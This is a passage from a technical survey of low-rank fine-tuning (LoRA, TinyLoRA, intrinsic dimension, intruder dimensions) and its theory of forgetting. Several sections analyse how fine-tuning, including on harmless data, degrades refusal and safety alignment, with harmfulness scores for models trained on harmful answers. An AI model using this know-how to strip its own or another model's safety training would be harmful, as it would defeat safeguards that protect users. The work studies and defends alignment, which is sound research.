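RoBERTa-Large has 355 million weights, so 207 is a very small number, but the 90% cutoff is easier to reach than it sounds. About two thirds of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so a model that always answers yes scores about 67%. Full fine-tuning brings RoBERTa-Large to about 91%, according to Hu and colleagues, and 90% of that is about 82%. Training 207 numbers to reach the cutoff therefore gives only about 60% of full fine-tuning's improvement over always answering yes.

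Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. The dimension fell steadily, even though pretraining never involved those tasks. Easy tasks, such as telling positive from negative reviews, had lower dimensions than hard ones at every stage. In a separate comparison of published models, the larger ones generally needed fewer dimensions on MRPC. Those models also differed in their pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

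Their explanation is that pretraining already supplies most of what a task requires, so fine-tuning only has to add a short description of the rest. They connect this to a generalization bound, which says that, with high probability, the error on new examples exceeds the error on the training examples by at most an amount that grows with $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.24. If $d$ were the full number of weights, it would be about 310, and the bound would guarantee nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

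The bound covers only models trained inside the subspace. Aghajanyan and colleagues say nobody had proved that ordinary training stays in such a subspace, though they thought experiments suggested it does. Later researchers used the idea to derive bounds with informative values. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2025) cites such results for single prediction tasks and for generative models, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) computes them for language models trained by reinforcement learning.

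### From few dimensions to low rank

Both studies inspired LoRA. Hu and colleagues reasoned that if a small subspace of the weights is enough for fine-tuning, the update to each weight matrix might also have a low "intrinsic rank".

They tested this on GPT-3 with ranks from 1 to 64. On the task of turning questions into database queries, training attention's query and value matrices gave 73.4% accuracy at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. Accuracy typically varied by 0.5 points between runs. The choice of matrices mattered more than the rank. With 18 million trained numbers in each case, training only the query matrices at rank 8 gave 70.4%, while training both the query and value matrices at rank 4 gave 73.7%.

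Hu and colleagues then compared the directions that different runs had learned. In a middle layer, the strongest input direction of a rank-8 update overlapped by more than 0.5 with that of a rank-64 update, but the other directions did not overlap significantly. Two rank-64 runs with different random starts also shared several directions, unlike two random matrices. Hu and colleagues infer that the top directions are the most useful and that many of the others may be noise from training. This is consistent with accuracy barely changing with rank. A LoRA update can therefore contain dozens of directions that the new task doesn't need but that could still disturb an earlier behavior.

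Hu and colleagues measured how much of a GPT-3 weight matrix lay along the four directions of its rank-4 update. That part had a norm of 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the matrix's own four strongest directions. The update therefore acted on directions that the matrix already used, though only weakly. The update's norm was 6.91, more than twenty times that of the part of the matrix along the same directions. If an earlier behavior depends on such weak directions, an update like this could overwhelm it while leaving the strongest directions almost unchanged.

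Hu and colleagues didn't expect a low rank to work for every task. They suggest that retraining the whole model could certainly beat a low-rank update if the new task were in a different language from the pretraining data.

### Why a small subspace is not a low-rank update

The random-subspace experiments don't establish the rank hypothesis, because training a few numbers can produce a high-rank update, as it does in the rescaling methods. With $d=1$, training RoBERTa-Large would change each 1024 by 1024 matrix by a multiple of a fixed random matrix, which almost surely has rank 1,024. Conversely, a low-rank update can require many trained numbers, since rank-one LoRA on the query and value matrices of GPT-3 trains 4.7 million. The evidence that low rank suffices comes from training with LoRA, and the MRPC result with 207 trained numbers adds little to it.

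Also, full fine-tuning may not stay within a small subspace even when one would be enough. In the toy problem it does, because all hundred numbers in a group receive the same gradient, so ordinary gradient descent moves in only ten directions. This isn't guaranteed in a neural network, where the gradient keeps changing direction during training.

Full fine-tuning can change a model's weights in many more dimensions than the task needs. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, took models that reason well but often comply with harmful requests, and trained them on harmful requests paired with refusals. Rank-one LoRA, which changes each matrix along a single direction, made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did when applied only to the feed-forward matrices. But in the 14-billion-parameter model, the full fine-tuning updates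 had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, so like effective rank it gives little weight to tiny singular values.

The number of dimensions a fine-tuning update appears to use depends heavily on the measure. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports a full fine-tuning update with 97% of full rank by one count but a stable rank 4.5 times lower than that of pure noise.

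LoRA also preserved more of the models' reasoning ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman conjecture that full fine-tuning harmed reasoning by updating the weights in unnecessary directions. That would support the rank hypothesis about forgetting, but a difference in update norm could produce the same result.

### Adapters with thirteen trained numbers

Recent work has pushed the number of trained parameters down much further. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which combines a small random subspace with low rank:

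$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_iP_i\Big)V^\top$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ hold the components of $W$ with the largest singular values, usually the top two. Each $P_i$ is a fixed random 2 by 2 matrix that mixes these components, and training changes only the numbers $v_i$. Many weight matrices can share the same $v_i$, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable number.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems. Reinforcement learning with only 13 trained parameters raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on worked solutions with the same number reached 83%. They argue that supervised training pushes the model to absorb every detail of the solutions, including irrelevant ones, whereas a reward for a correct answer carries at most one bit of information. *Low-Rank Adaptation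 Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, similarly reports that ordinary LoRA has matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at minimal rank.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. In a second experiment, with baseline scores from another study, the same model starts at 88.2% on the same problems, and training 13 numbers raises its score to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the necessary knowledge and only need to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

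In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested their own version of TinyLoRA on ten models. Training only four numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 6.9 points on a harder set of math problems. For Llama 3.1, Mistral and DeepSeek models of similar size, training one to four numbers changed accuracy by at most 1.9 points on either of the two main tests. LoRA at rank 32 raised the Llama and Mistral models' accuracy by about 19 points on the grade-school problems, so both had plenty of room to improve, but their random subspaces apparently contained no useful direction.

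Within the Qwen2.5 family, Morris and colleagues found that larger models need fewer trained parameters to come close to full fine-tuning, which agrees with what Aghajanyan and colleagues found across published models. But models of nearly equal size can differ greatly in how many they need. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would fit the view that intrinsic dimension measures how much of a task a model has left to learn. A figure like 207 or 13 therefore can't be assumed to hold for another model.

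### Few dimensions may be enough to undo a behavior

If a few trained numbers can teach a task, a few may also be enough to remove an earlier behavior. Refusal looks especially vulnerable. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments, rank-one LoRA was enough to add it. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) proposes a rank-one change that strengthens refusal and describes an earlier finding that a single direction in the internal vectors of many chat models controls whether they refuse. *LoX* (2025) hypothesizes that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting the few strongest directions of the safety update. If so, a low-rank update has enough capacity to do this.

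Even if fine-tuning in a small subspace can remove refusal, that doesn't make the loss likely. A random 207-dimensional subspace of RoBERTa-Large's weight space captures, on average, less than a millionth of the squared length of any fixed direction. The same is true of any one direction that would help with MRPC, but training still found a solution because a great many different weight changes improve the score. Refusal would be similarly easy to lose if a great many weight changes remove it. One could test this by fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data in increasingly large random subspaces and recording when refusal starts to fail. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured how little it takes to add refusal, but this is only indirect evidence about losing it.

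In their theoretical model, a simplified linear regression, a LoRA rank higher than the new task needs damages the earlier ability in proportion to the excess rank divided by that ability's intrinsic dimension. Reasoning presumably has a high dimension, so it should tolerate excess rank well. Consistent with this, LoRA lost its advantage when the ability to preserve was ordinary instruction following. The formula also implies that a low-dimensional behavior such as refusal should be among the first to suffer when someone later fine-tunes the model at an unnecessarily high rank, but the experiments did not test this.

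The number of trained parameters also doesn't measure how much an update overlaps with the directions that existing behavior uses. TinyLoRA confines its updates to the strongest directions of each matrix it changes, so even with a single trained number it acts on directions that much of the model's existing behavior may use. Morris et al. and Kulkarni et al. scored their models only on mathematics, so their results don't show what happened to refusal. In at least one case, the method with fewer trained parameters did more harm. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code led to broad misbehavior with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning.

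## What theory says about rank, direction and curvature

The number of trained parameters doesn't determine how much an update harms an earlier behavior. For small updates, a Taylor expansion shows what does. Let $\mathcal L_{\text{old}}$ be the model's loss on the earlier behavior, for instance its error in predicting the refusals it learned in safety training. List all the weights as one long vector $\theta$, and the update as a vector $\delta$ in the same order. Then

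$$\mathcal L_{\text{old}}(\theta+\delta)\approx \mathcal L_{\text{old}}(\theta)+\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{old}}\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{old}}$ gives the slope of the loss in each direction. The Hessian $H$ gives the loss's curvature, or how quickly the slope changes as the weights move.

Steele writes the first-order term as $\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{old}}\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradient and the update. The term is proportional to the norm of the update. It is zero if the update is perpendicular to the gradient, and negative if the update improves the old behavior.

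If the earlier training has converged, the gradient is close to zero, so this term is small for every update and most of the change comes from curvature. Let $q_i$ be the eigenvectors of $H$, which are perpendicular directions, and $\lambda_i$ the curvature along each. Then

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta=\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot\delta)^2$$

Doubling the update quadruples this term, but movement along a direction with zero curvature adds nothing to it.

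### What the expansion implies for rank, norm and overlap

The small matrix with the edited entry shows this exactly. Its edited behavior is to output $(1,2)$ for the input $e_2$, so the loss here is half the squared distance from that output. The gradient is zero at the start. $\Delta_{\text{erase}}$ has norm 1 and raises the loss by 0.5, while $\Delta_{\text{spare}}$ has norm 5 but leaves the loss at zero, because the loss has no curvature along the entry that $\Delta_{\text{spare}}$ changes.

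The same calculation works for any single weight matrix if the loss is half the squared change in its output, averaged over the inputs $x$ that the old behavior involves. Let the update have singular values $\sigma_j$ and input directions $v_j$. The loss is then

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\lVert\Delta W x\rVert^2=\tfrac12\sum_j\sigma_j^2\;\mathbb E\big[(v_j\cdot x)^2\big]$$

where $\mathbb E$ means the average. All three candidate predictors appear in this formula. The rank is the number of terms in the sum, the squared norm is the sum of the $\sigma_j^2$, and $\mathbb E[(v_j\cdot x)^2]$ measures how strongly the old behavior's inputs lie along each direction of the update.

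The norm of the weight change determines the damage by itself only if the curvature is the same in every direction. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that weight changes of similar norm led to very different losses of general ability. It also reports that many methods meant to stabilize fine-tuning only slowed the decline. Once models trained with these methods had learned the new task as well as models trained without them, they had lost the same amount of general ability.

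Rank has no effect of its own in the formula, because at a fixed norm a higher rank spreads the same total over more terms. If the directions are random, the expected damage is the same at rank 1 and rank 1,000, although the actual damage varies more among rank-1 updates. Higher rank would cause more forgetting if it let training produce a larger update or reach directions that do more harm.

Overlap matters, but the simple subspace measure counts all directions equally. The formula weights each direction by the update's size along it and by the curvature there, so a tiny update may do little harm even when it overlaps heavily with the old behavior's directions.

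Experiments provide good evidence that the curvature term describes real language models. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues replaced $H$ with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast a model's output probabilities change as its weights move. The Fisher matrix equals $H$ if the loss is the KL divergence from the original model. Across 30 tasks on LLaMA-3-8B, the formula explained 99.1% of the variation in how much alignment degraded. But it needs the finished update as an input, so it can't show why one fine-tuning method produces a more harmful update than another.

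The norm also can't be made arbitrarily small, because the weights must move some distance to learn the new task. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove this in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* for models trained by squared error on a few examples. If the outputs on those examples must change by $\rho$ in total, and moving the weights by one unit changes those outputs by at most $\sigma_{\max}$, the weights must move by at least $\rho/\sigma_{\max}$. If every direction in which the examples pull the weights also changes the outputs on other inputs by at least $\gamma$ per unit, the typical change in those outputs is at least $\gamma\rho/\sigma_{\max}$. This result is exact for linear models and holds up to a constant factor for nonlinear models that stay close to their starting weights.

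The bound weakens as the number of examples grows because it depends on the single direction that affects other inputs least. It also counts every change in output, harmful or not. Awasthi and colleagues tested it on linear and simple nonlinear models, where spillover followed this kind of overlap rather than the distance the weights moved.

Steele argues that rank matters only if the old and new tasks use similar subspaces. In artificial tasks with controlled angles between these subspaces, forgetting hardly changed between ranks 1 and 32. But Steele's formula for when rank matters is based on an observed pattern rather than on the expansion. The tests on real data also used only three ranks, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

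### An exactly solvable model of LoRA

The expansion takes the update as given. To work out which updates training produces, Marchetta and colleagues studied a network simple enough to solve. A teacher, which is a small network with fixed random weights, supplies correct answers for random inputs of 1,000 numbers, and a student network learns to match them. The teacher has five hidden units and the student has ten. Each of the teacher's hidden units responds to one direction in the input, called a feature. The student trains on this teacher and then on a second one, whose features have correlation $c$ with those of the first. The correlation ranges from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical features.

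At the switch, Marchetta and colleagues freeze the student's first-layer weights $J_s$ and add a LoRA update of rank $r$:

$$J=J_s+\frac{1}{\sqrt r}BA$$

Each task has its own output weights, and those for the first task stay frozen too. Any forgetting must therefore come from the change in the first layer.

Although the student has thousands of weights, its error on both tasks depends mainly on a short list of overlaps, which here are scaled inner products between weight vectors. The list covers the student's units, the features of both teachers and the rows of $A$. For very large inputs these overlaps follow exact differential equations, so one can calculate the whole course of training. Simulations with inputs of 1,000 numbers closely matched the equations. For example, the student's alignment with the first teacher is

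$$R=R_s+\frac{1}{\sqrt r}B\Lambda^\top$$

where $R_s$ is the alignment at the switch and $\Lambda$ holds the overlaps between the rows of $A$ and the first teacher's features. If the adapter's directions are perpendicular to those features, $\Lambda$ is zero and the alignment doesn't change. The first-task error can still rise, because random inputs vary in every direction and the adapter then adds an unrelated signal to the hidden units. So overlap with the old features does not account for all of the damage, even in this model.

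When the two tasks were half similar ($c=0.5$) and the rank was 5, full fine-tuning quickly raised the error on the first task. LoRA raised it less. LoRA learned the second task more slowly at first but eventually reached about the same error on it as full fine-tuning.

This advantage may not carry over to ordinary LoRA, because Marchetta and colleagues initialize $A$ at zero and $B$ at nonzero values, the reverse of the usual initialization. They argue that the usual initialization causes severe forgetting in their setting because the random rows of $A$ immediately disturb the student's alignment with the first task.

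They then varied the rank from 1 to 10. The second task needs a rank of about 5, one for each of its teacher's features, and raising the rank further only added forgetting. This fits the rank hypothesis, but they did not hold the norm of the update fixed, so larger updates could also explain the extra forgetting.

**Forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity.** Unrelated tasks use nearly perpendicular features and hardly interfere, while very similar tasks can share features. In between, the second task uses some of the same directions as the first but needs them to do something different. This pattern could help explain why studies disagree about whether separation between tasks increases or reduces forgetting, since the answer would depend on the range of similarity each study covers.

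LoRA's advantage also depends on how far training on the first task has gone. Early on, the student's hidden units learn similar mixtures of the teacher's features. After much longer training, they specialize, and individual units match individual features. To reach that stage, Marchetta and colleagues trained the student on forty times as many examples and changed its starting output weights. LoRA then forgot as much as full fine-tuning at the same second-task error, because both methods rewrote the specialized units. Forgetting now fell as the tasks became more similar, instead of peaking at intermediate similarity.

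Marchetta and colleagues consider the unspecialized stage more realistic, because developers usually stop training once a model performs well enough. Their theory doesn't show which stage better describes refusal in a language model. If the specialized stage does, low rank alone would not protect refusal.

### Protecting the units that matter

Marchetta and colleagues also tested whether protecting important units reduces forgetting. They ranked the student's hidden units by the size of their output weights for the first task, froze the top five and let LoRA change only the other five. For the same improvement on the second task, the student forgot much less of the first than it did with ordinary LoRA.

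In the controls, freezing five random units also reduced forgetting, but by less than freezing the important ones. Freezing the five least important units caused more forgetting than ordinary LoRA, because the whole update fell on the units most important to the first task. All three versions allowed updates of the same rank, so the differences came from which units were trained. Freezing the important units still reduced forgetting after specialization, but the student could learn the second task only if at least five units remained trainable and the rank was at least five.

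The same ordering appeared with real images. In one test on handwritten digits, a two-layer network first learned to separate digits below 5 from the rest, then to separate even digits from odd ones. The network forgot the most under full fine-tuning and the least under LoRA with protected units.

A larger test trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with many layers, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The network learned 50 classes first, then the other 50 in five groups of ten. In each layer, the method protected half of the channels, which play the role of hidden units, and a few more after each group.

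| Method | Average accuracy on a new group just after learning it (%) | Average change in accuracy on earlier groups by the end (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.1 | −15.9 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 85.9 | −11.9 |
| Full fine-tuning, important channels protected | 84.9 | −7.2 |
| LoRA, important channels protected | 84.3 | −6.1 |

The methods that forgot less also learned slightly less, but when Marchetta and colleagues compared the methods at equal improvement on the new group, the protected version of LoRA still forgot the least. They also measured how much of each LoRA update fell on the half of the channels that mattered most for the first 50 classes. The share was about half at every rank, as chance would predict, so low rank did not steer the update away from important channels.

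Freezing a channel did not fully preserve its output, because its inputs from earlier layers still changed. This effect does not occur in the two-layer theory, and it would presumably be larger in a language model with dozens of layers. Marchetta and colleagues ran this test three times on one architecture, and they claim to show only the order of the methods, not the size of the gaps between them. They also warn against applying the theory's numbers to large networks.

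### How training can bend toward safety-related directions

Fine-tuning on harmless data often damages safety. If safety depends on a few directions among billions, an update in a random direction should barely affect them, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) confirms this. One reason for the damage may be that real updates aren't random and point partly into the sensitive directions from the start. The paper shows that damage could occur even if updates initially avoid those directions.

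Take a model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, both starting at zero. Its safety loss is $\tfrac12y^2$, so only changes in $y$ do harm. The fine-tuning loss is $-x-xy$. At the start, its gradient calls for a change in $x$ alone, which is perfectly safe. But as soon as $x$ is positive, increasing $y$ also lowers the fine-tuning loss. With very small training steps, after time $t$,

$$x\approx t,\qquad y\approx\tfrac12t^2,\qquad \text{safety loss}\approx\tfrac18t^4$$

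The training path begins perpendicular to the sensitive direction and then bends into it. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16, so safety seems stable for a while and then declines quickly.

Springer and colleagues generalize this in what they call the Alignment Instability Condition. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, $F$ the Fisher matrix for the safety behavior, and $P$ the projection onto its $d$ most sensitive directions. The condition has three parts:

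- **Low-rank sensitivity:** $F$ has curvature of at least $\lambda$ along $d$ directions and very little along all the others combined.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the starting gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so $\lVert Pg\rVert\le\varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$.
- **Curvature coupling:** the gradient turns toward the sensitive directions as training proceeds, so $\lVert F^{1/2}P\,(\nabla g)\,g\rVert\ge\gamma$.

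Here $\nabla g$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, and $(\nabla g)\,g$ is the acceleration of the weights along the training path. In the toy model, $d = \lambda = \gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$.

From these conditions they prove that the curvature-weighted movement into the sensitive directions is at least about $\tfrac12\gamma t^2$ early in training, apart from an initial drift proportional to $\varepsilon$. Since the safety loss depends on the square of that movement, they conclude that it grows at least in proportion to $t^4$, which is their quartic law.

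The proof of the drift is sound, but the proof of the quartic law omits an error term that can be of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ for small $t$. The law itself can fail, as it does when the safety loss in the toy model is changed to $\tfrac12(y-\tfrac12x^2)^2$. The gradient and curvature of the safety loss at the start stay the same, so all three parts of the condition still hold. But the set of weights with no safety loss is now curved, and training follows it closely, so the safety loss grows only as $t^8/128$. At $t=0.5$ it is about 0.00003, while the quartic law gives 0.008. An appendix allows the sensitive directions to rotate during training, but its proof omits the same kind of error term.

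The bending is therefore real, but it does not make damage inevitable, contrary to what Springer and colleagues claim. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Springer, later made a more cautious claim, giving conditions under which protection based on the starting directions can fail. In the original toy model, keeping every step perpendicular to $y$ would prevent all the damage. This defense would fail only if the sensitive directions themselves changed.

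The theory also assumes that the starting model is already optimal at the safety behavior, which makes the first-order term exactly zero. A weaker condition in an appendix still requires a zero gradient, because it rules out any small step that improves safety, and a nonzero gradient would allow one. A real safety-trained model probably has some first-order term left, and it could dominate early in fine-tuning.

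### What the tests on language models covered

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA at rank 64. They then sent each model 520 harmful requests, and another model scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
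| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 math problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 instructions selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Reckless financial tips | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Wrong medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but LLaMA was no more harmful than before after LoRA training on summaries or math problems. LoRA protected LLaMA better than full fine-tuning on most of the datasets, but not on financial advice or openly harmful answers, and it protected Qwen little on any dataset. They used the same learning rate for both methods, with three passes over the data for LoRA and one for full fine-tuning. They didn't match the methods on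 how well they learned the new task. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate, so some of its advantage on LLaMA may come from learning less.

To test the theory, they first checked whether the safety curvature lies in a few directions. For each weight matrix, they took the gradients from 100 safe answers, compressed each to 4,096 numbers, and built a Fisher matrix from the results. Its eigenvalues fell off sharply. Some of that drop is guaranteed if each answer contributes one gradient, because the matrix can then have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096. The decline among the largest eigenvalues is better evidence that the curvature is concentrated, but it doesn't show that the other directions are safe.

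Springer and colleagues then computed an overlap score, $\delta^\top F\delta$, from each update and the Fisher matrix of the original model. Under full fine-tuning, the score was higher for the harmful and bad-advice datasets than for the benign ones. It did not clearly distinguish the instructions selected to weaken safety, although these raised LLaMA's harmfulness to 3.70. Under LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness. They suggest either that LoRA introduces prominent new directions that make the original Fisher matrix less informative, or that LoRA's damage depends more on curvature coupling.

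The score is twice the curvature term of the expansion, so it depends on the update's norm as well as overlap. Doubling an update's length without changing its direction quadruples the score. Separating the two effects would require dividing the score by the squared norm or comparing updates of equal norm.

These experiments also don't test the bending mechanism, because a high score at the end of training could come from an update that pointed into the sensitive directions from the start. Distinguishing the two would require measuring the overlap of the first gradients and then the curvature coupling. Springer and colleagues measured neither, and they say that calculating the coupling requires too much computation for models of this size.

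*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) casts some doubt on their description of safety as a region of sharp curvature. It reports that safety training left the safety-related curvature lower than in a baseline model, and that fine-tuning on harmless data then raised it, mainly in the feed-forward parts of the late layers. This doesn't refute low-rank sensitivity, because a few directions could still have much higher curvature than the rest even when overall curvature is lower. But if fine-tuning changes the curvature this much, a Fisher matrix computed before training may miss the directions that matter by the end.

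## What the weights look like after LoRA and after full fine-tuning

LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same accuracy on a new task but produce very different weight matrices. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors of each matrix before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted the matrix's strongest directions slightly, while LoRA added new strong directions that resembled none of the original ones. They call these new directions intruder dimensions and attribute much of LoRA's forgetting to them.

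### How to find an intruder dimension

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the singular vectors of a matrix before fine-tuning, and let $y$ be a singular vector of the same matrix afterward. Then $y$ is an intruder dimension if

$$\max_i\,|\cos(y,x_i)|<\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a threshold such as 0.5. To count intruders, an experimenter computes the singular value decomposition of both matrices, takes the $k$ strongest singular vectors of the fine-tuned one, and compares each with every $x_i$. The total for a model is the sum over its matrices. Shuttleworth and colleagues mostly used $k=10$ and repeated the count for many values of $\epsilon$.

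An intruder only has to be a mixture of many old directions. It doesn't have to lie outside the space they span, which is usually the whole space. A vector made of five old directions in equal parts has a cosine of 0.45 with each, so it counts as an intruder at $\epsilon=0.5$. This can't happen in a plane, where every vector has a cosine of at least 0.71 with one of two perpendicular directions. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector's largest cosine with any old direction can be as low as 0.016.

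They applied the test to RoBERTa-base, which they trained on six classification tasks with LoRA ranks from 1 to 64. They also applied it to larger models that other groups had released: LLaMA-7B models trained to follow instructions, and LLaMA2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on math or code.

Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruders among the ten strongest directions, even with $\epsilon$ as high as 0.6 to 0.9. LoRA produced them in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16 and in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256. At rank 2,048, a LLaMA2-7B model trained on math had none and looked much like the fully fine-tuned one. The one exception was in the LLaMA2-7B models trained on code, where LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar numbers of intruders when the count went beyond the ten strongest directions. The researchers attribute this to how different code is from ordinary text.

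An intruder dimension develops gradually during training, as its singular value grows and its direction keeps changing. Changing LoRA's random starting values barely affected the number of intruder dimensions, but freezing $A$ and training only $B$ reduced it sharply. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that multiplying two trained matrices exaggerates the differences between their singular values, which concentrates the update in a few directions.

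### Why LoRA creates intruders

The simplest way to make an intruder dimension is to add a rank-one matrix in a random direction. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to every singular vector of the original matrix. If the added matrix has a larger singular value than any in the original, the top singular vector of the sum will be close to the random one.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculated how strong such an update has to be. For a square matrix with singular values $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_n$, the critical value of the update's largest singular value is

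$$\bar\theta=\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z}{z^2-\sigma_i^2}\right)^{-1}$$

with $z$ slightly larger than $\sigma_1$. Every term in the average is at least $1/z$, so $\bar\theta$ is never larger than $z$, and it is smaller if many of the old singular values are close to the largest. An update can therefore create an intruder even if it is weaker than the strongest direction of the original matrix.

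They tested the formula on 18 LoRA adapters in seven models by scaling each finished update up and down until the first intruder appeared. The formula predicted that scale to within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices. Guessing the median scale for each adapter did equally well (83%), but finding the median requires running the scaling test first, and the formula doesn't. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, the formula identified the one with the intruder 89% of the time on average.

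They also built artificial updates of equal norm for Qwen2.5-7B. An update in a single random direction created intruders in every matrix. An update spread over 16 random directions had to be three times as large to do so. An update along the matrix's own strongest directions never created an intruder at any size they tried. The number of intruders therefore depends on the update's norm, how concentrated it is, and how much it overlaps with the strongest original directions. A link between intruders and forgetting is consistent with all three hypotheses about loss.

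This helps explain why full fine-tuning rarely creates intruders. Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found intruders in 0.5% of the Qwen matrices and 0.0% of the Llama matrices. The updates spread over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama, and their largest component outside each matrix's own strongest directions was less than 1% of the critical value. Xie and Alanwar attribute the low rates to this spreading, and say LoRA concentrates a comparable amount of change in fewer directions.

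Spreading can explain only part of this, though. Dividing an update equally among 385 directions at a fixed norm lowers its largest singular value by a factor of about 20, but these updates were 100 to 200 times below the critical value. They must also have been smaller than a LoRA update that creates an intruder, or have lain mostly along the matrix's strongest directions.

The contrast between the methods is also weaker in many newer models, because LoRA creates few intruders in them. With the same training recipe at rank 256, the share of matrices with an intruder was 91% in Mistral-7B, between 8% and 17% in the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, 6% in Qwen3-8B, and zero in OLMo-2-7B.

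The effect of rank on intruders depends on the learning rate. In the RoBERTa runs by Shuttleworth's group, intruders became less common as the rank increased. The group set $\alpha$ to $2r$ and kept the product of $\alpha$ and the learning rate constant, so the learning rate fell from 0.0012 at rank 1 to about 0.00002 at rank 64. Xie and Alanwar also set $\alpha$ to $2r$ but used the same learning rate at every rank. In their Mistral-7B runs, the share of matrices with an intruder rose from 49% at rank 8 to 91% at rank 256. Raising the rank therefore does not prevent intruders by itself, and the RoBERTa trend may be partly due to the lower learning rates.

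The pattern may not extend beyond language models either. Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LoRA*, counted intruders in RoBERTa and in ViT-Base, an image classifier. Full fine-tuning gave some of the lowest counts in RoBERTa but some of the highest in ViT-Base. They also found that the count did not reliably track the gap between training and test loss, although this gap measures overfitting to the new task rather than forgetting of old ones.

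### Do intruders cause forgetting?

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa with rank-8 LoRA at several learning rates and counted the intruders after each pass over the data. The rank correlation between this count and forgetting, measured on text like the pretraining data, was 0.971 for the RoBERTa models and 0.59 for the LLaMA2-7B models. Neither group showed a significant correlation between the number of intruders and accuracy on the new task.

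A correlation of 0.971 is very high, but higher learning rates and longer training normally make the whole update larger too, so the norm hypothesis would predict much the same pattern.

To test for causation, they changed the intruders directly. In each matrix they took the strongest intruder, with singular value $\sigma_i$ and singular vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$, and rescaled it by a factor $\lambda$:

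$$W=W_0+\Delta W+(\lambda-1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ changes nothing, and $\lambda=0$ removes the intruder. The results for LLaMA2-7B were as follows, as percentage changes from the fine-tuned model:

| Training data and LoRA rank | Accuracy, $\lambda=0.3$ | Forgetting, $\lambda=0.3$ | Accuracy, $\lambda=0.7$ | Forgetting, $\lambda=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 16 | −15.0 | −46.5 | −2.7 | −28.2 |
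| Math, 64 | −5.8 | −29.1 | +0.3 | −14.2 |
| Math, 256 | −0.1 | −33.3 | +0.5 | −15.5 |
| Code, 16 | −1.6 | −37.5 | −0.1 | −13.2 |
| Code, 64 | −5.0 | −12.7 | +0.3 | −4.3 |
| Code, 256 | −4.3 | −12.8 | −0.9 | −7.0 |

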